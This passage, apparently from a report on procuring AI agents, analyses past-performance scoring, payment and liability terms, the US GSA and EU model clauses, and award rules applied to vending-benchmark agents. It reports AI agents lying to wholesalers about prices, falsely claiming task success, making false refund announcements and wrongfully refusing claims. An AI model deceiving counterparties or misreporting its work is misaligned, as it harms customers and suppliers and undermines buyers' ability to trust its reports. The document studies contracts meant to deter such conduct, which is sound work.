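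If the threat works, the retailer never has to carry it out. But if a supplier does cheat, two years of the full handicap cost the retailer about $60,000 in higher prices, to punish cheating that saved $8,000. The retailer will be tempted to forgive, and suppliers may expect that. The 2025 paper also covers the case of a buyer that has made no commitment. With the figures above, that buyer's threat of a permanent handicap is credible only if the checks are worth at least $28,600 a year more than they cost. Otherwise the retailer would rather treat both suppliers alike and do without the checks. Publishing the handicap in the tender rules makes it harder for the retailer to back out.

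Public buyers may not have this option. US federal rules allow past performance as an award criterion, but European Union rules exclude it, according to Albano and colleagues. They show that a buyer can instead punish all suppliers together by cutting the highest price it will accept. In the example, the buyer would pay no more than $60,000 after any failure, and at that price neither supplier could afford to bid in one tender out of four. The threat is credible only if the basic service is worth at most $180,000 a year to the buyer, since a buyer that valued it more highly would not risk going without it.

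### A trial on the Roman power grid

Acea, which supplies electricity and water in and around Rome, tried a milder version on the firms that maintain its grid. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, studied its results in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2023).

In October 2007, after fatal accidents, Acea's engineers began auditing randomly chosen work sites against a list of 136 items, including materials, machinery and safety measures. They told the contractors only that Acea was modernizing its audits. In December, Acea revealed that in future auctions it would give a 75% weight to price and a 25% weight to the contractor's audit score over the previous twelve months. Under that formula, ten more points of compliance would offset a price higher by 3.3% of the maximum allowed, or about €17,000 on an average contract.

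Before the announcement, contractors complied with about 25% of the audited items. The share passed 80% before the first auction under the new rule and then settled at around 90%. Nobody audited Acea's other contractors in the same trade this way, so they offer no comparison, but the timing suggests that the announcement mattered. Compliance also improved more on items with more weight in the score.

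Prices barely changed. Andreyanov and colleagues compared Acea's auctions with those of other utilities and found no significant overall effect on prices between the announcement of the new rule and its start. Contractors offered larger discounts at first, perhaps because they needed contracts to build up a record, but later reversed them. The researchers estimated from their model that, once the rule was in force, closer competition cut the winner's profit by about 12%, which helped to offset the winner's higher costs.

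Delays and cost overruns did not get worse, even though auditing a fixed list might be expected to divert effort from problems like these that were not on it. Acea's customers also had fewer long blackouts relative to customers of other utilities. Leakage from Acea's water network, which the scheme did not cover, showed no such improvement.

The contractors opposed the scheme, and new managers dropped it after 36 auctions. Compliance stayed high for years afterwards, but by then inspectors had gained the power to stop work after serious violations, so scoring contractors on their records may not be the only reason.

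Auditors could mark nearly everything on Acea's list as a pass or a fail. The contracts already included penalties, but Acea did not enforce them because the courts were too slow. The trial is therefore better evidence for scoring false refund announcements than for scoring grudging service. Acea also had 8,974 audits of 73 contractors over ten years, far more data than most buyers of agents will have.

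### What score to give a newcomer

Scoring past performance could keep out new suppliers, who have none. Acea gave a newcomer the average score of the other bidders. Butler, Carbone and colleagues tested several such rules with 243 participants in a laboratory in Rome (*Past performance and entry in procurement*, 2020).

Two established firms competed in three auctions, and each winner chose whether to deliver low quality at a cost of €1.50 or high quality at €2. A firm that delivered high quality and won the next auction received twice its bid. Before the third auction, a newcomer decided whether to give up a sure €1 to compete. It could produce low quality for 12.5 cents. The researchers varied how much the newcomer would receive if it won.

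| Newcomer's payment | High quality in auction 1 | Auction 2 | Auction 3 | Entry compared with no scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 18% | 9% | 6% | – |
| Its bid | 82% | 57% | 14% | Lower, but not significantly |
| 1.5 times its bid | 77% | 49% | 17% | 8 to 10 points higher |
| Twice its bid | 78% | 60% | 9% | 8 to 10 points higher |

The middle rule, which gave newcomers a moderate starting score, brought in more of them and much better quality. The buyer's average cost rose by 4% under this rule, which was not statistically significant, and by about 12% under the most generous one. The newcomer in this experiment had a huge cost advantage, so real entrants may be harder to attract.

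Quality collapsed in the third auction under every rule because there was no later auction in which to earn the reward. Under the repeat-purchase condition, quality should also collapse when a supplier is about to leave the market.

### What an AI agent's record should attach to

A developer may replace its model within months, and the new version can behave better or worse than the old one, as happened in Andon Labs' simulations. A twelve-month record like Acea's might describe two or three models that are no longer on sale.

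Suppose the correlation in conduct between one version and the next is 0.3, and conduct varies about as much among new models as among old ones. If a developer's last model made 20 fewer false statements than average per 1,000 tickets, the best prediction for its next model is 6 fewer than average. At $500 for each false statement per 1,000 tickets, as in the earlier example, the retailer should value that record at $3,000 instead of $10,000. If the retailer also tests the new model's conduct, the old record should count for even less.

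A record of past performance can also deter bad conduct, but only if it follows whoever would lose future profit if the record were bad. The retailer could attach the record to the model version, the developer, or the deployed configuration (the version plus its instructions, tools and filters).

| Record attached to | What it predicts best | Whom it can deter | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
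| Model version | The same version in similar work | Almost nobody once a successor is ready | Release a new version |
| Developer | Habits that persist across versions, such as weak testing | The developer | Sell through a new company or brand |
| Deployed configuration | The same agent in the same job | Whoever set it up, while it stays in use | Change any part of it |

The configuration's record is the best basis for predicting conduct at the refund desk, since one added line of instructions can change how often an agent hands customers to staff. That record also grows most slowly, because it starts again with each change. The version's record includes more data but mixes refund desks with other jobs.

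The retailer can use past incidents both to predict conduct and to deter cheating if it records the exact configuration involved in each one. To predict conduct, it should count only incidents involving the version on offer and give more weight to those with similar configurations. To deter cheating, it should apply a separate, published handicap to the responsible company, which would remain after a new release. A developer that had fixed the problem would then get full credit in the new conduct test but still carry the handicap for the old incident.

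If a reseller supplies the agent, the retailer should lower the reseller's score, because the reseller signed the contract and can switch to a more honest model. The model's developer should share the blame if other resellers' agents using the same model have the same fault. If only one reseller's agent refuses valid claims, the cause is more likely to be that reseller's instructions than the model.

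This bookkeeping matters more when the rule for newcomers is generous. If new suppliers start with the average score, a supplier with a below-average score gains by returning under another name. The retailer should therefore give that starting score only to companies whose owners and underlying models are both new to it, or at least check whether either already has a record.

### Who could pool the records

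One retailer's handicap may be enough to stop a supplier from removing a payment check, but it will hardly affect how a developer trains its models. Suppose more careful training costs $2 million a year and each buyer brings the developer $10,000 a year in profit. At a discount factor of 0.54, permanently losing one buyer costs the developer about $11,700. About 170 buyers would have to leave over the same misconduct before careful training paid for itself.

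US federal agencies already record contractors' performance in a common database. Private buyers could pool incident reports through a trade association, an insurer or an online marketplace for agents. An insurer would mostly see harm that led to a claim, so it would miss customers who gave up on refunds they were owed. A marketplace would see more but might earn a commission on the agents it is supposed to judge.

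Pooling records also spreads mistakes. *Should I share or should I not?* (Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, 2025) models two buyers that permanently ban suppliers for poor quality but sometimes ban an honest one by accident. Suppose an honest supplier wins half of each buyer's tenders, and one buyer misjudges 1% of its deliveries while the other misjudges 20%. After five rounds, the supplier has a 98% chance of still being allowed to sell to the careful buyer if the two keep separate ban lists, but only 58% if they share one. A shared ban is a heavier punishment and should deter cheating more, but a supplier that expects to be banned anyway has less reason to be honest. It might also avoid the careless buyer's tenders to protect its standing with the other.

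Buyers can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and letting each buyer decide what handicap to apply. A shared entry would contain the relevant part of the log, the configuration and the rule the agent broke. It should also give the number of conversations reviewed, because otherwise a supplier with a million conversations would look worse than one with a thousand.

### How suppliers could game or contest the record

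The simplest way for a supplier to keep a clean record is to control the evidence. If it hosts the logs, it can delete them early, and a confidentiality clause can stop a buyer from telling others what happened. The retailer should keep its own copy of the logs and refuse to sign such a clause.

A supplier could also behave well on small contracts and cheat on a large one. If skipping the checks saved $80,000 instead of $8,000, the threat of losing the $11,700 of future profit in the example would no longer deter the supplier. The retailer can make the handicap grow with the size of the contract, but no handicap can take away more than the supplier's future profit.

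Competitors may report false incidents, and suppliers may dispute true ones. Staff who want to avoid disputes may give everyone good marks, which makes the score useless. Acea chose sites and audit teams at random, told each firm its own score privately and published the overall distribution. A buyer of agents could choose conversations and graders at random, report the scores the same way, and give the supplier a fixed time to answer each finding using the log. If the buyer and supplier still disagree, a second grader who doesn't know which supplier is involved could decide.

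## Payment, liability and contract terms after the award

A handicap in the next tender doesn't affect a supplier until the retailer buys again. If bad conduct comes to light after delivery, remedies under the current contract can take effect sooner, but some require more proof than others.

| Remedy | What the retailer has to prove | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld payment | The work failed a check named in the contract | The supplier, up to its fee |
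| Warranty | The agent fell short of a stated promise | The supplier, up to the promised repair or refund |
| Damages | A breach, a loss, and that one caused the other | The supplier, up to any cap and its ability to pay |
| Insurance | The event falls within the policy | The insurer, between the deductible and the limit |
| Suspension | Often nothing | The retailer loses the service and the supplier its fees |
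| Leaving early | Nothing, if the contract allows it | The retailer pays to switch |

### Paying for closed tickets

Payment per completed task can make conduct worse if the agent reports its own successes, even though it looks like a safeguard because the supplier earns nothing when its agent fails.

Supplier A earns $460 per 1,000 tickets whether it charges 46 cents for each ticket or 50 cents for each resolved one. Suppose A could retrain its agent to pass to staff the 55 tickets that it now closes with a false statement or a wrongful refusal. A would still earn $460 if it charged per ticket, but would earn $27.50 less if it charged per resolved ticket. Charging per resolved ticket therefore gives A a reason to leave the agent as it is, even though those 55 tickets cost the retailer $275.

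*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) simulated a personal assistant working through 3,000 tasks, 20 times under each of four payment schemes. In the second scheme, the buyer paid a bonus of half the task's value whenever the assistant claimed success. Net value is the value of completed tasks minus running costs and payments, in the simulation's own units.

| Scheme | Tasks that really succeeded | Net value to the buyer |
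|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 5,269 |
| Bonus for claimed success | 54.7% | −3,166 |
| Bonus with checks | 63.2% | −766 |
| Bonus with checks, better allocation of models and earned permissions | 81.1% | 6,986 |

The unchecked bonus cost the buyer about 8,400 units and produced almost no extra work. Checks improved the results, but the buyer still lost money. The checks cost only about 540 units, so most of the loss came from payments that exceeded the value of the improvement.

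Two of the simulation's assumptions limit what it can show about bonuses. Its formula for false claims does not include the bonus, so the assistant falsely claims success equally often with or without one. The simulation therefore can't show that payment makes agents lie more. Its formula for success also lets full effort raise the chance of success by at most about 7.5 percentage points, so the bonus could improve results only slightly. Su accepts that the simulation cannot establish the size of such effects in a real product.

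Su's simulation also rewards the AI system itself with computing budget, whereas the retailer pays a company. The company might respond much more strongly, because it can change the agent's training or instructions. In a separate experiment with two real language models and 60 tasks, Su found that describing rewards in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. The retailer should therefore aim its payment terms at the supplier.

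Those terms have to rest on evidence the supplier doesn't control, such as the payment record or calls to customers a month later. If the retailer audited a random 1,000 of its 100,000 yearly tickets and recognized 80% of the bad closings among them, it would find about 44 bad closings by A. Withholding the fee for those would cost A $22, while A earns $2,750 a year from all its bad closings. To cancel that gain, the retailer would have to charge A $62.50 for each case it found, and a court might refuse to enforce a charge so far above the $5 loss.

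The contract can avoid this problem by applying the sample's rate to all the tickets. If there are 44 cases in a sample of 1,000, they then count as 4,400 for the year. A would return $2,200 in fees and owe $22,000 in damages at $5 a case. Sampling error could move that total by about 30% either way, so the parties might agree to use the low end of the range.

Several checks catch more false claims than one, provided they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss 40% of false claims, only 6.4% get past all three. But a check against payment records and a check by a language model that has not been given the refund policy would both miss an invented 14-day limit, because neither uses the policy.

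### Paying enough for the better model

A supplier can also save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model. If it charges per token (a unit of text about as long as a short word), as suppliers commonly do, it keeps the saving, and the buyer may put a poor answer down to chance. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) began the study of contracts designed to discourage this.

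Saig and colleagues instead make payment depend on an automatic check of quality. In the simplest case, a cheap model costs the supplier c₁ per task and passes the check with probability p₁, and a better one costs c₂ and passes with probability p₂. The supplier will use the better model if the payment for each pass is at least

**t = (c₂ − c₁) / (p₂ − p₁)**

Suppose the models cost 10 and 30 cents per ticket and pass 70% and 90% of the time. The retailer must pay $1 per pass, or 90 cents per ticket on average, for work that costs 30 cents. If the check were noisier, so that the models passed 75% and 85% of the time, the average payment would rise to $1.70.

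The average payment depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. If harder tickets halved both rates, to 35% and 45%, the retailer would pay $2 per pass but still an average of 90 cents per ticket. Saig and colleagues found the same pattern in code-generation tests, where the contract depended on the models' relative success rates, not on the difficulty of the task. For conversations graded on a scale, the best contract they computed paid nothing for poor answers, a fixed sum for ordinary ones and more for exceptional ones. A buyer who doesn't know the supplier's costs can design the contract around an upper limit on the cost difference. In their experiments, this raised payments only slightly.

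These contracts are expensive partly because the supplier never has to pay anything back. If the retailer in the first example pays 40 cents for each pass and collects 60 cents for each failure, the better model earns the supplier an average of 30 cents per ticket and the cheap one 10 cents, so each just covers its cost. Slightly raising both the payment for success and the charge for failure would make the better model more profitable than the cheap one. The retailer's average cost falls from 90 cents to little more than 30, but the supplier now bears the risk of bad luck and will probably want compensation for it.

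Paying an agent's vendor for each passed check rewards good conduct only if good conduct passes more often. If the check is whether a ticket stayed closed, an agent that announces refunds without making them may pass more often than an honest one. If it does, any payment per pass favours the dishonest agent, and a higher payment widens the gap.

A buyer will struggle to detect a substituted model from the model's answers alone. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* cites a 2025 investigation in which Cai and colleagues reached this conclusion after trying many methods, and proposed hardware that can verify which model ran. The 2026 paper studies a cheaper approach, in which the buyer runs an inexpensive first check and uses the result to decide whether to pay for a closer one. At the refund desk, software could compare every announced refund with the payment record. If it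 flagged 3% of 100,000 tickets, reading those would cost $4,500 at $1.50 each, compared with $150,000 for reading them all. Staff would still need to read some unflagged tickets to find problems such as invented policies.

Suppose the better model costs 20 cents more per ticket and adds 40 cents of value, but only a 20-cent inspection can reveal which model the supplier used. Inspecting every ticket would use up the whole gain. Random inspection is cheaper, and in theory the buyer could cut its cost almost to zero by inspecting more and more rarely while promising larger and larger payments for a good result. The paper treats this as unrealistic. It reaches a workable solution by assuming either that the buyer can't commit to a given chance of inspection or that an inspection can only reduce the payment.

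### Voiding the contract after a failed test

Payment can also depend on whether the supplier told the truth in its bid. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) designed an auction for buyers who can't judge the quality of data until it arrives. Sellers bid a price and a level of quality under a second-score rule. The buyer tests the data after delivery, and if the test indicates lower quality than the seller claimed, the contract is void and the seller gets nothing, although it has already borne the cost.

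Sellers gain by exaggerating when there is no test, but Hu and colleagues proved that with the test, an almost truthful bid is close to the best a seller can do. The seller slightly understates its quality to be safe and raises its price a little to cover the remaining risk of failure. Both distortions shrink as the buyer purchases more data, because the test becomes more accurate.

The retailer could ask each supplier to state its agent's rate of false statements, then spend $4,500 checking 3,000 real conversations. Suppose C correctly claims four false statements per 1,000 conversations, so the sample should contain about 12. If 13 or more voided the contract, C would fail about 42% of the time and would need to raise its price by roughly 74% to break even. If the limit were 21 instead, C would fail about 1% of the time and would need to raise its price by only 1%. The higher limit would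 still catch an agent with twice the claimed rate about 76% of the time, and it would almost certainly catch B's agent, which makes 15 per 1,000, if B made the same claim as C.

In this auction, each seller's quality is fixed, so the test helps the buyer choose a good seller but gives sellers no reason to improve. That suits an agent whose training is finished, but the retailer would have to repeat the test after each new version. Voiding the contract also does not help customers the agent has already misled.

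### Warranties, damages and insurance

A warranty helps only if someone can measure whether the product meets it. A warranty of "honest service" would leave an arbitrator with the same difficulty as a clause on fair treatment. A better one would promise at most five false statements per 1,000 conversations, name who samples the conversations and who grades them, and apply to every later version. The usual remedy is repair or a refund, so the retailer would still bear the cost of any customers it lost.

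Damages can cover those losses too, but the retailer has to prove them. It can document staff time spent on a false refund announcement but can hardly prove that a particular customer would have bought three more jackets. If the contract sets a sum per case, the retailer doesn't have to prove the amount it lost. Suppliers often limit their total liability to about a year's fees, which for A would be $46,000. That covers the $27,500 of ordinary harm its agent does in a year, but it might cover only a small part of the cost of leaking thousands of addresses.

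Insurance suits rare, large losses. An insurer has no reason to charge less than $27,500 to cover harm that it expects to cost $27,500 every year. But if a $2 million leak has a one-in-500 chance of happening in a year, the expected annual loss is $4,000, and the retailer might willingly pay $6,000 to insure against it. A supplier with full cover has less reason to prevent the leak, so the insurer may require a deductible and tests of the agent. Insurers also risk one faulty model causing losses for thousands of customers at once.

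The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 through a product called aiSure, which pays when a system falls below an agreed level. The buyer is covered only for what the policy measures, so if it measures resolved tickets, A's agent could mislead customers all year without triggering a payment. A newer firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Ordinary business policies may not cover harm caused by an agent. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A retailer should check its existing policy before relying on it.

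Suspending A's agent requires the least proof, but it would cost the retailer roughly $300 a day. The agent handles about 274 tickets a day and resolves 252 of them. Having staff resolve those instead would cost about $504 a day at $2 a ticket, while the retailer would save $126 in fees and about $75 in harm from bad closings. The net cost is too much to pay to stop the usual false statements, but very little if the agent has started to reveal customers' addresses. The retailer can make leaving A permanently less expensive by keeping its own copy of the logs, policies and instructions in a format that another supplier can use.

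### The American clause for public buyers

The US government has written several of these terms into a proposed standard clause, 552.239-7001. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, issued a first draft on March 6, 2026, and a revised one on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system they used. Each system had to summarize the steps between a request and its answer, including which model handled the request and why. That would have addressed model substitution directly, though it relied on the supplier's own system to report accurately. Before replacing a model, suppliers had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try the new one alongside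 the old, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. The government could also export its conversation histories in open formats, which would have made it easier to leave a supplier.

GSA issued the final clause in the autumn as a deviation from its usual regulations. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19 and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots and agentic systems that handle government data, and it overrides conflicting commercial terms. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. The table compares the March draft with the final terms that Will reported.

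| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy |
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Testing | Automated tests by the government at any time | Right to automated tests kept |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
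| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The government can most easily enforce the terms that need little proof. It can run its own tests and suspend the model without showing a breach. It is harder to prove that a supplier failed to give notice of a change, because only "material" changes require notice. Under the March draft, the seven-day notice period began when the supplier identified the change, so a supplier that never tested its updates might never have had to report one.

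The clause gives less protection against the agent's conduct. If an agent wrongly tells a citizen that a benefit payment is on its way, the supplier may still have made reasonable efforts, and the government would have to show that the design, training or configuration was careless. Decommissioning costs cover removing the system, not the harm it did, and the supplier would owe at most $100,000 of these costs on a $400,000 order. The published terms also set no limit on broken promises to outsiders or on wrongful refusals.

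### What suppliers object to

Many suppliers objected that the clause made them answer for models they don't control. In comments on the June draft, described in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), the software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. The chipmaker Nvidia worried instead that the draft could pass duties on to publishers of openly available models, who may have no contract with the government and never see its data. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called those duties unworkable and asked for a phased introduction.

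Palantir has a point about training, because a reseller can't change how a model was trained. But a reseller chooses which model to offer, can test it, and can demand promises from its developer. If neither the reseller nor the developer accepts responsibility for a false statement, the government or the citizen bears the loss. GSA made some concessions to suppliers. In the final clause, it passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, and asks the main contractor to use its "best efforts" to vet them. The June draft had already added written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

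Another objection is that the standards are vague. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thought officials could still use the accuracy wording to put political pressure on a supplier, though less easily than under earlier drafts. A right to suspend without proof protects the buyer from hidden misconduct but lets the buyer punish a supplier for unrelated reasons. Suppliers may raise their prices to cover that risk or decline to bid.

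### The European model clauses

Public buyers in the European Union can use voluntary model clauses, updated in March 2025 by a procurement network that the European Commission supports. A full version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits. A lighter version covers other systems, which would normally include an AI agent on a refund desk.

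The full version makes many of the Act's requirements contractual duties. The supplier must manage risks, document the system, ensure that it keeps logs, allow for human oversight and meet agreed levels of accuracy. It must also submit to audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people they affect. A citizen whose claim an agent wrongly refused would probably get more help from these terms than from the American clause, which mainly covers government data and the government's own use of the model.

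The European clauses leave payment, acceptance and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that adopts them still has to decide what a breach will cost the supplier. Neither set specifies how many false statements an agent may make. A buyer using either set would have to add that limit, a method for sampling conversations, and the sum due when the agent exceeds the limit.

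## Five award rules applied to the same three agents

A buyer's choice of agent can depend as much on the award rule as on the agents. Suppose a vending company wants an agent to run one machine for a year and is considering three that Andon Labs tested in its simulated vending business. The company knows each agent's average balance at the end of the simulated year and its API cost, which is what the developer charges for a year's use of the model.

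| Agent | Balance | API cost per run | Known lies to wholesalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | Yes |

The example illustrates the rules and is not advice on these products. The results date from September 2026. By mid-November, 新智元 reported, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with $16,484.

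The company considers five rules:

1. **Ratio points.** An agent gets up to 60 points for its balance, in proportion to the highest balance, and up to 40 for price, in proportion to the lowest API cost.
2. **Money terms.** The company subtracts the API cost from the balance.
3. **Ratio points plus conduct.** The company adds up to 20 points for conduct to the total from Rule 1.
4. **Score cap.** Any balance above $14,000 counts as $14,000. Conduct decides between agents that reach the cap, and price decides if their conduct is equal.
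5. **Minimum standard.** The company excludes any agent known to have lied to wholesalers, then applies Rule 2 to the rest.

The table shows the winner under each rule, and how it would change if Andon Labs were wrong about Astra or about Sol.

| Rule | Findings correct | Astra also lies | Sol is also honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ratio points | Sol | Sol | Sol |
| 2. Money terms | Astra | Astra | Astra |
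| 3. Ratio points plus conduct | Sol | Sol | Sol |
| 4. Score cap | Astra | Sol | Sol |
| 5. Minimum standard | Astra | Nobody | Astra |

### Points and dollars give different winners

Under Rule 1, Sol gets about 96 points, Astra 65 and Opus 5.5 44. Sol scores 4.2 points less than Astra for its balance, which is $1,087 lower, but 34.9 points more for price, because its API cost is $706 lower. A dollar of API cost therefore counts almost 13 times as much as a dollar of balance. That would be reasonable only if a dollar earned in the simulation were worth about 8 cents to the company. Astra would win if price were worth 7 of the 100 points instead of 40.

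A cheap losing bid could also reverse the award, as with supplier F's bid in the earlier tender. If an agent that performed as badly as Grok 4.3, which ended its simulated year with $35, entered at a hypothetical $10 a run, Sol's total would fall to 59.6 and Astra's to 60.5.

Under Rule 2, Astra is worth $14,705, Sol $14,324 and Opus 5.5 $8,759. Astra leads Sol by $381, but Andon Labs gives the uncertainty in Astra's balance alone as ±$1,074. If that is a standard error and Sol's balance is equally uncertain, there is about a 40% chance that Sol is really worth more. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Astra under this rule if a run cost less than about $1,780.

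Rule 2 also assumes that a simulated dollar is worth a real one. Astra's extra balance covers its extra cost only if a simulated dollar is worth at least 65 cents. In the competitive Arena games, Sol averaged $10,530, 27% less than it made alone. If competition reduced Astra's balance by the same percentage, its lead would shrink to about $87. Real trading could be even harder, since all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' real-money test lost money.

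Neither Rule 1 nor Rule 2 takes conduct into account, so the winner stays the same whatever Andon Labs finds in the logs.

### Correcting for the simulated token charge

The balance may already include a charge for using the model. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of the benchmark, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens among the agent's instructions. Output tokens are the ones the model writes. If the simulation deducts that charge, Rule 2 counts part of the model's cost twice. The company should add the simulated charge back before it subtracts the real bill:

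corrected value = balance + $100 × millions of output tokens − API cost

Andon Labs reports that models average 60 to 100 million output tokens per run, but Astra may have written far fewer. Its whole bill was $810, which would cover 60 million output tokens only if they cost $13.50 per million or less. If Astra's developer charges $50 per million, $810 would buy at most 16.2 million. The simulated charge would then be at most $1,620, and Astra's corrected value would be between $14,705 and $16,325.

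At that price, the corrected value is probably well below the top of the range, because the bill also covers input, and an agent rereads much of its history before each message. If output made up a quarter of Astra's bill, Astra would have written about 4 million tokens and its corrected value would be $15,110. To overtake Astra, Sol would then need to have written about 7.9 million tokens, which its $104 bill could cover only if output tokens cost less than about $13 per million.

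The correction could therefore widen Astra's lead or reverse it, depending on how many tokens each model generated. It would put Opus 5.5 ahead of Sol only if Opus 5.5 had generated about 56 million more tokens, which would fit its bill only if the price were below $8.60 per million tokens.

The API costs may also be too high. Andon Labs calculates them from list prices, without the caching discount that many developers give on text the model has recently processed. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space's *Reality* that they use caching in Vending-Bench 2. If caching cut every bill in half, the totals under Rule 1 would stay the same, because only the ratios between prices matter. Under Rule 2, Astra's lead would grow from $381 to $734, because its bill is the largest.

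### Where the conduct points come from

Under Rule 3, if the company gives Astra all 20 conduct points and the other two agents none, Astra's total rises to 85, but Sol still wins with 96. No set of conduct scores could change this result, because Sol leads by about 31 points under Rule 1. A developer that knew these figures would have no reason to make its agent more honest to win the contract.

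The company could keep the total at 100 by taking the 20 points from another criterion. The result then depends on which criterion it chooses.

| Points for balance, price and conduct | Astra | Sol | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 and 20 | 85 | **96** | 44 |
| 40, 40 and 20 | 65 | **77** | 33 |
| 60, 20 and 20 | **83** | 76 | 40 |

Conduct changes the award only if its points are taken from price, where Sol gets its lead. Moving about 16.4 points from price to conduct would produce a tie. The result in the last row also depends on the conduct finding. If Astra had lied as much as Sol and also got no conduct points, Sol would win 76 to 63.

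Buyers who advertise a 20% weight on conduct should therefore check whether it could change the award. They can do this by giving the likely winner no conduct points and its closest rival full marks. If the likely winner still wins, they are paying for a conduct test that can't affect their choice.

### Letting conduct decide above $14,000

Under Rule 4, both Astra and Sol get credit for $14,000. Astra wins because it has no known lies. Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the cap, so its conduct has no effect on the result.

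The rule leaves out the $1,087 that Astra makes above Sol's balance and the $706 more that it costs. If the company gave no value to earnings above the cap but still subtracted price, Sol would be ahead by $706. By choosing Astra on conduct, the company is in effect paying up to $706 a year for its better record. That may be a sensible price, but the company should decide deliberately whether to pay it.

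This rule depends on the conduct finding more than the other four do. If Astra also lies to wholesalers, or if Sol's false statements were honest mistakes, the two agents tie on conduct and Sol wins on price. With a cap of $15,000, the result would no longer depend on that finding, because Astra would reach the cap and Sol would not.

The exact cap matters because Sol's balance exceeds it by only $428. If Sol's balance is as uncertain as Astra's, there is about a one-in-three chance that its true average is below $14,000. Astra would then win by having the higher balance, unless its own true average was even lower than Sol's.

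These results offer little support for a cap as a defence against hidden misconduct, since Astra has both the highest balance of the three and the best conduct record. The agents also haven't reached a level where further earnings would be worthless. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's balance. A company that wants conduct to decide between Astra and Sol would do better to put a dollar value on conduct than to cap the balance.

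### Excluding agents that lie

Rule 5 leaves only Astra, which wins regardless of its balance or price. This result depends on the company's view that no profit can make up for a lie to a wholesaler. A standard against price-fixing would not exclude Sol or Opus 5.5, since Andon Labs found no collusion by either.

The finding against Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be a misunderstanding. In one email, it quoted prices about a fifth lower than it had paid and claimed an earlier distributor had charged them. It also described about three weeks of dealings with that distributor as "months".

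The finding in Astra's favour is less certain. Astra told no lies in six runs, but at 95% confidence that result is still consistent with its lying in up to about 39% of runs. If Andon Labs found one lie in a seventh run, no agent would qualify. The buyer would then have to do without an agent or relax the standard after seeing the results, which would invite complaints from the suppliers it had excluded.

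If Sol turned out to be honest, it would qualify but lose to Astra by the same $381 as under Rule 2. If the company scored the qualifying agents with ratio points, Sol would win instead. A company that sets a minimum standard therefore still needs a sound scoring rule.

The standard also leaves Astra without a competitor. This costs the company nothing if it pays the published API price, but in a negotiated tender, Astra's supplier could charge more once it knew the others had failed.

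### How much harm justifies a switch

A company that uses money terms can subtract the expected yearly harm from each agent's misconduct. Let k be the real value of a simulated dollar, and H the amount by which Sol's yearly harm exceeds Astra's. The company should choose Astra when

**H > $706 − $1,087 × k**

By choosing Sol, the company saves the first figure in API costs and gives up the second in simulated earnings.

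| Value of a simulated dollar | Better buy if harm is equal | Extra harm that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Astra, by $381 | More than $381 from Astra |
| $0.65 | About equal | Almost any |
| $0.50 | Sol, by $163 | More than $163 from Sol |
| $0.25 | Sol, by $434 | More than $434 from Sol |
| $0 | Sol, by $706 | More than $706 from Sol |

If Sol's misconduct costs at least $706 a year more than Astra's, the company should choose Astra even if simulated earnings don't predict real ones at all. A 2% yearly chance of a $40,000 dispute with a wholesaler would be enough, since the expected loss is $800. Opus 5.5 becomes a serious candidate only if the other two agents do much more harm than it does. If each simulated dollar counts as a real one, Sol would have to cause $5,565 more harm a year than Opus 5.5, and Astra $5,946 more.

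The thresholds rise if the company doubts the conduct finding. Suppose it believes there is a 70% chance that Astra is harmless and a 30% chance that it does as much harm as Sol. The expected difference in harm between them is then 70% of Sol's harm. If simulated dollars are worth nothing, Sol's harm must exceed about $1,010 before the company should switch to Astra. If each simulated dollar is worth 50 cents, Sol's harm must exceed about $230.

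The company also has to decide whose losses to count. When Sol invents a quote and gets cheaper stock, the wholesaler bears the loss and the company's balance goes up. If the company counts only its own losses, it should include the risk of disputes and the cost of goods that Sol kept without being charged. If it also cares about the wholesalers, it should add their losses.

All these amounts are for one machine. For 200 machines, choosing Sol would save $141,200 a year in API costs. Spread across them, a $100,000 scandal over lies to wholesalers would come to $500 per machine. That would justify choosing Astra only if a simulated dollar were worth more than about 19 cents.
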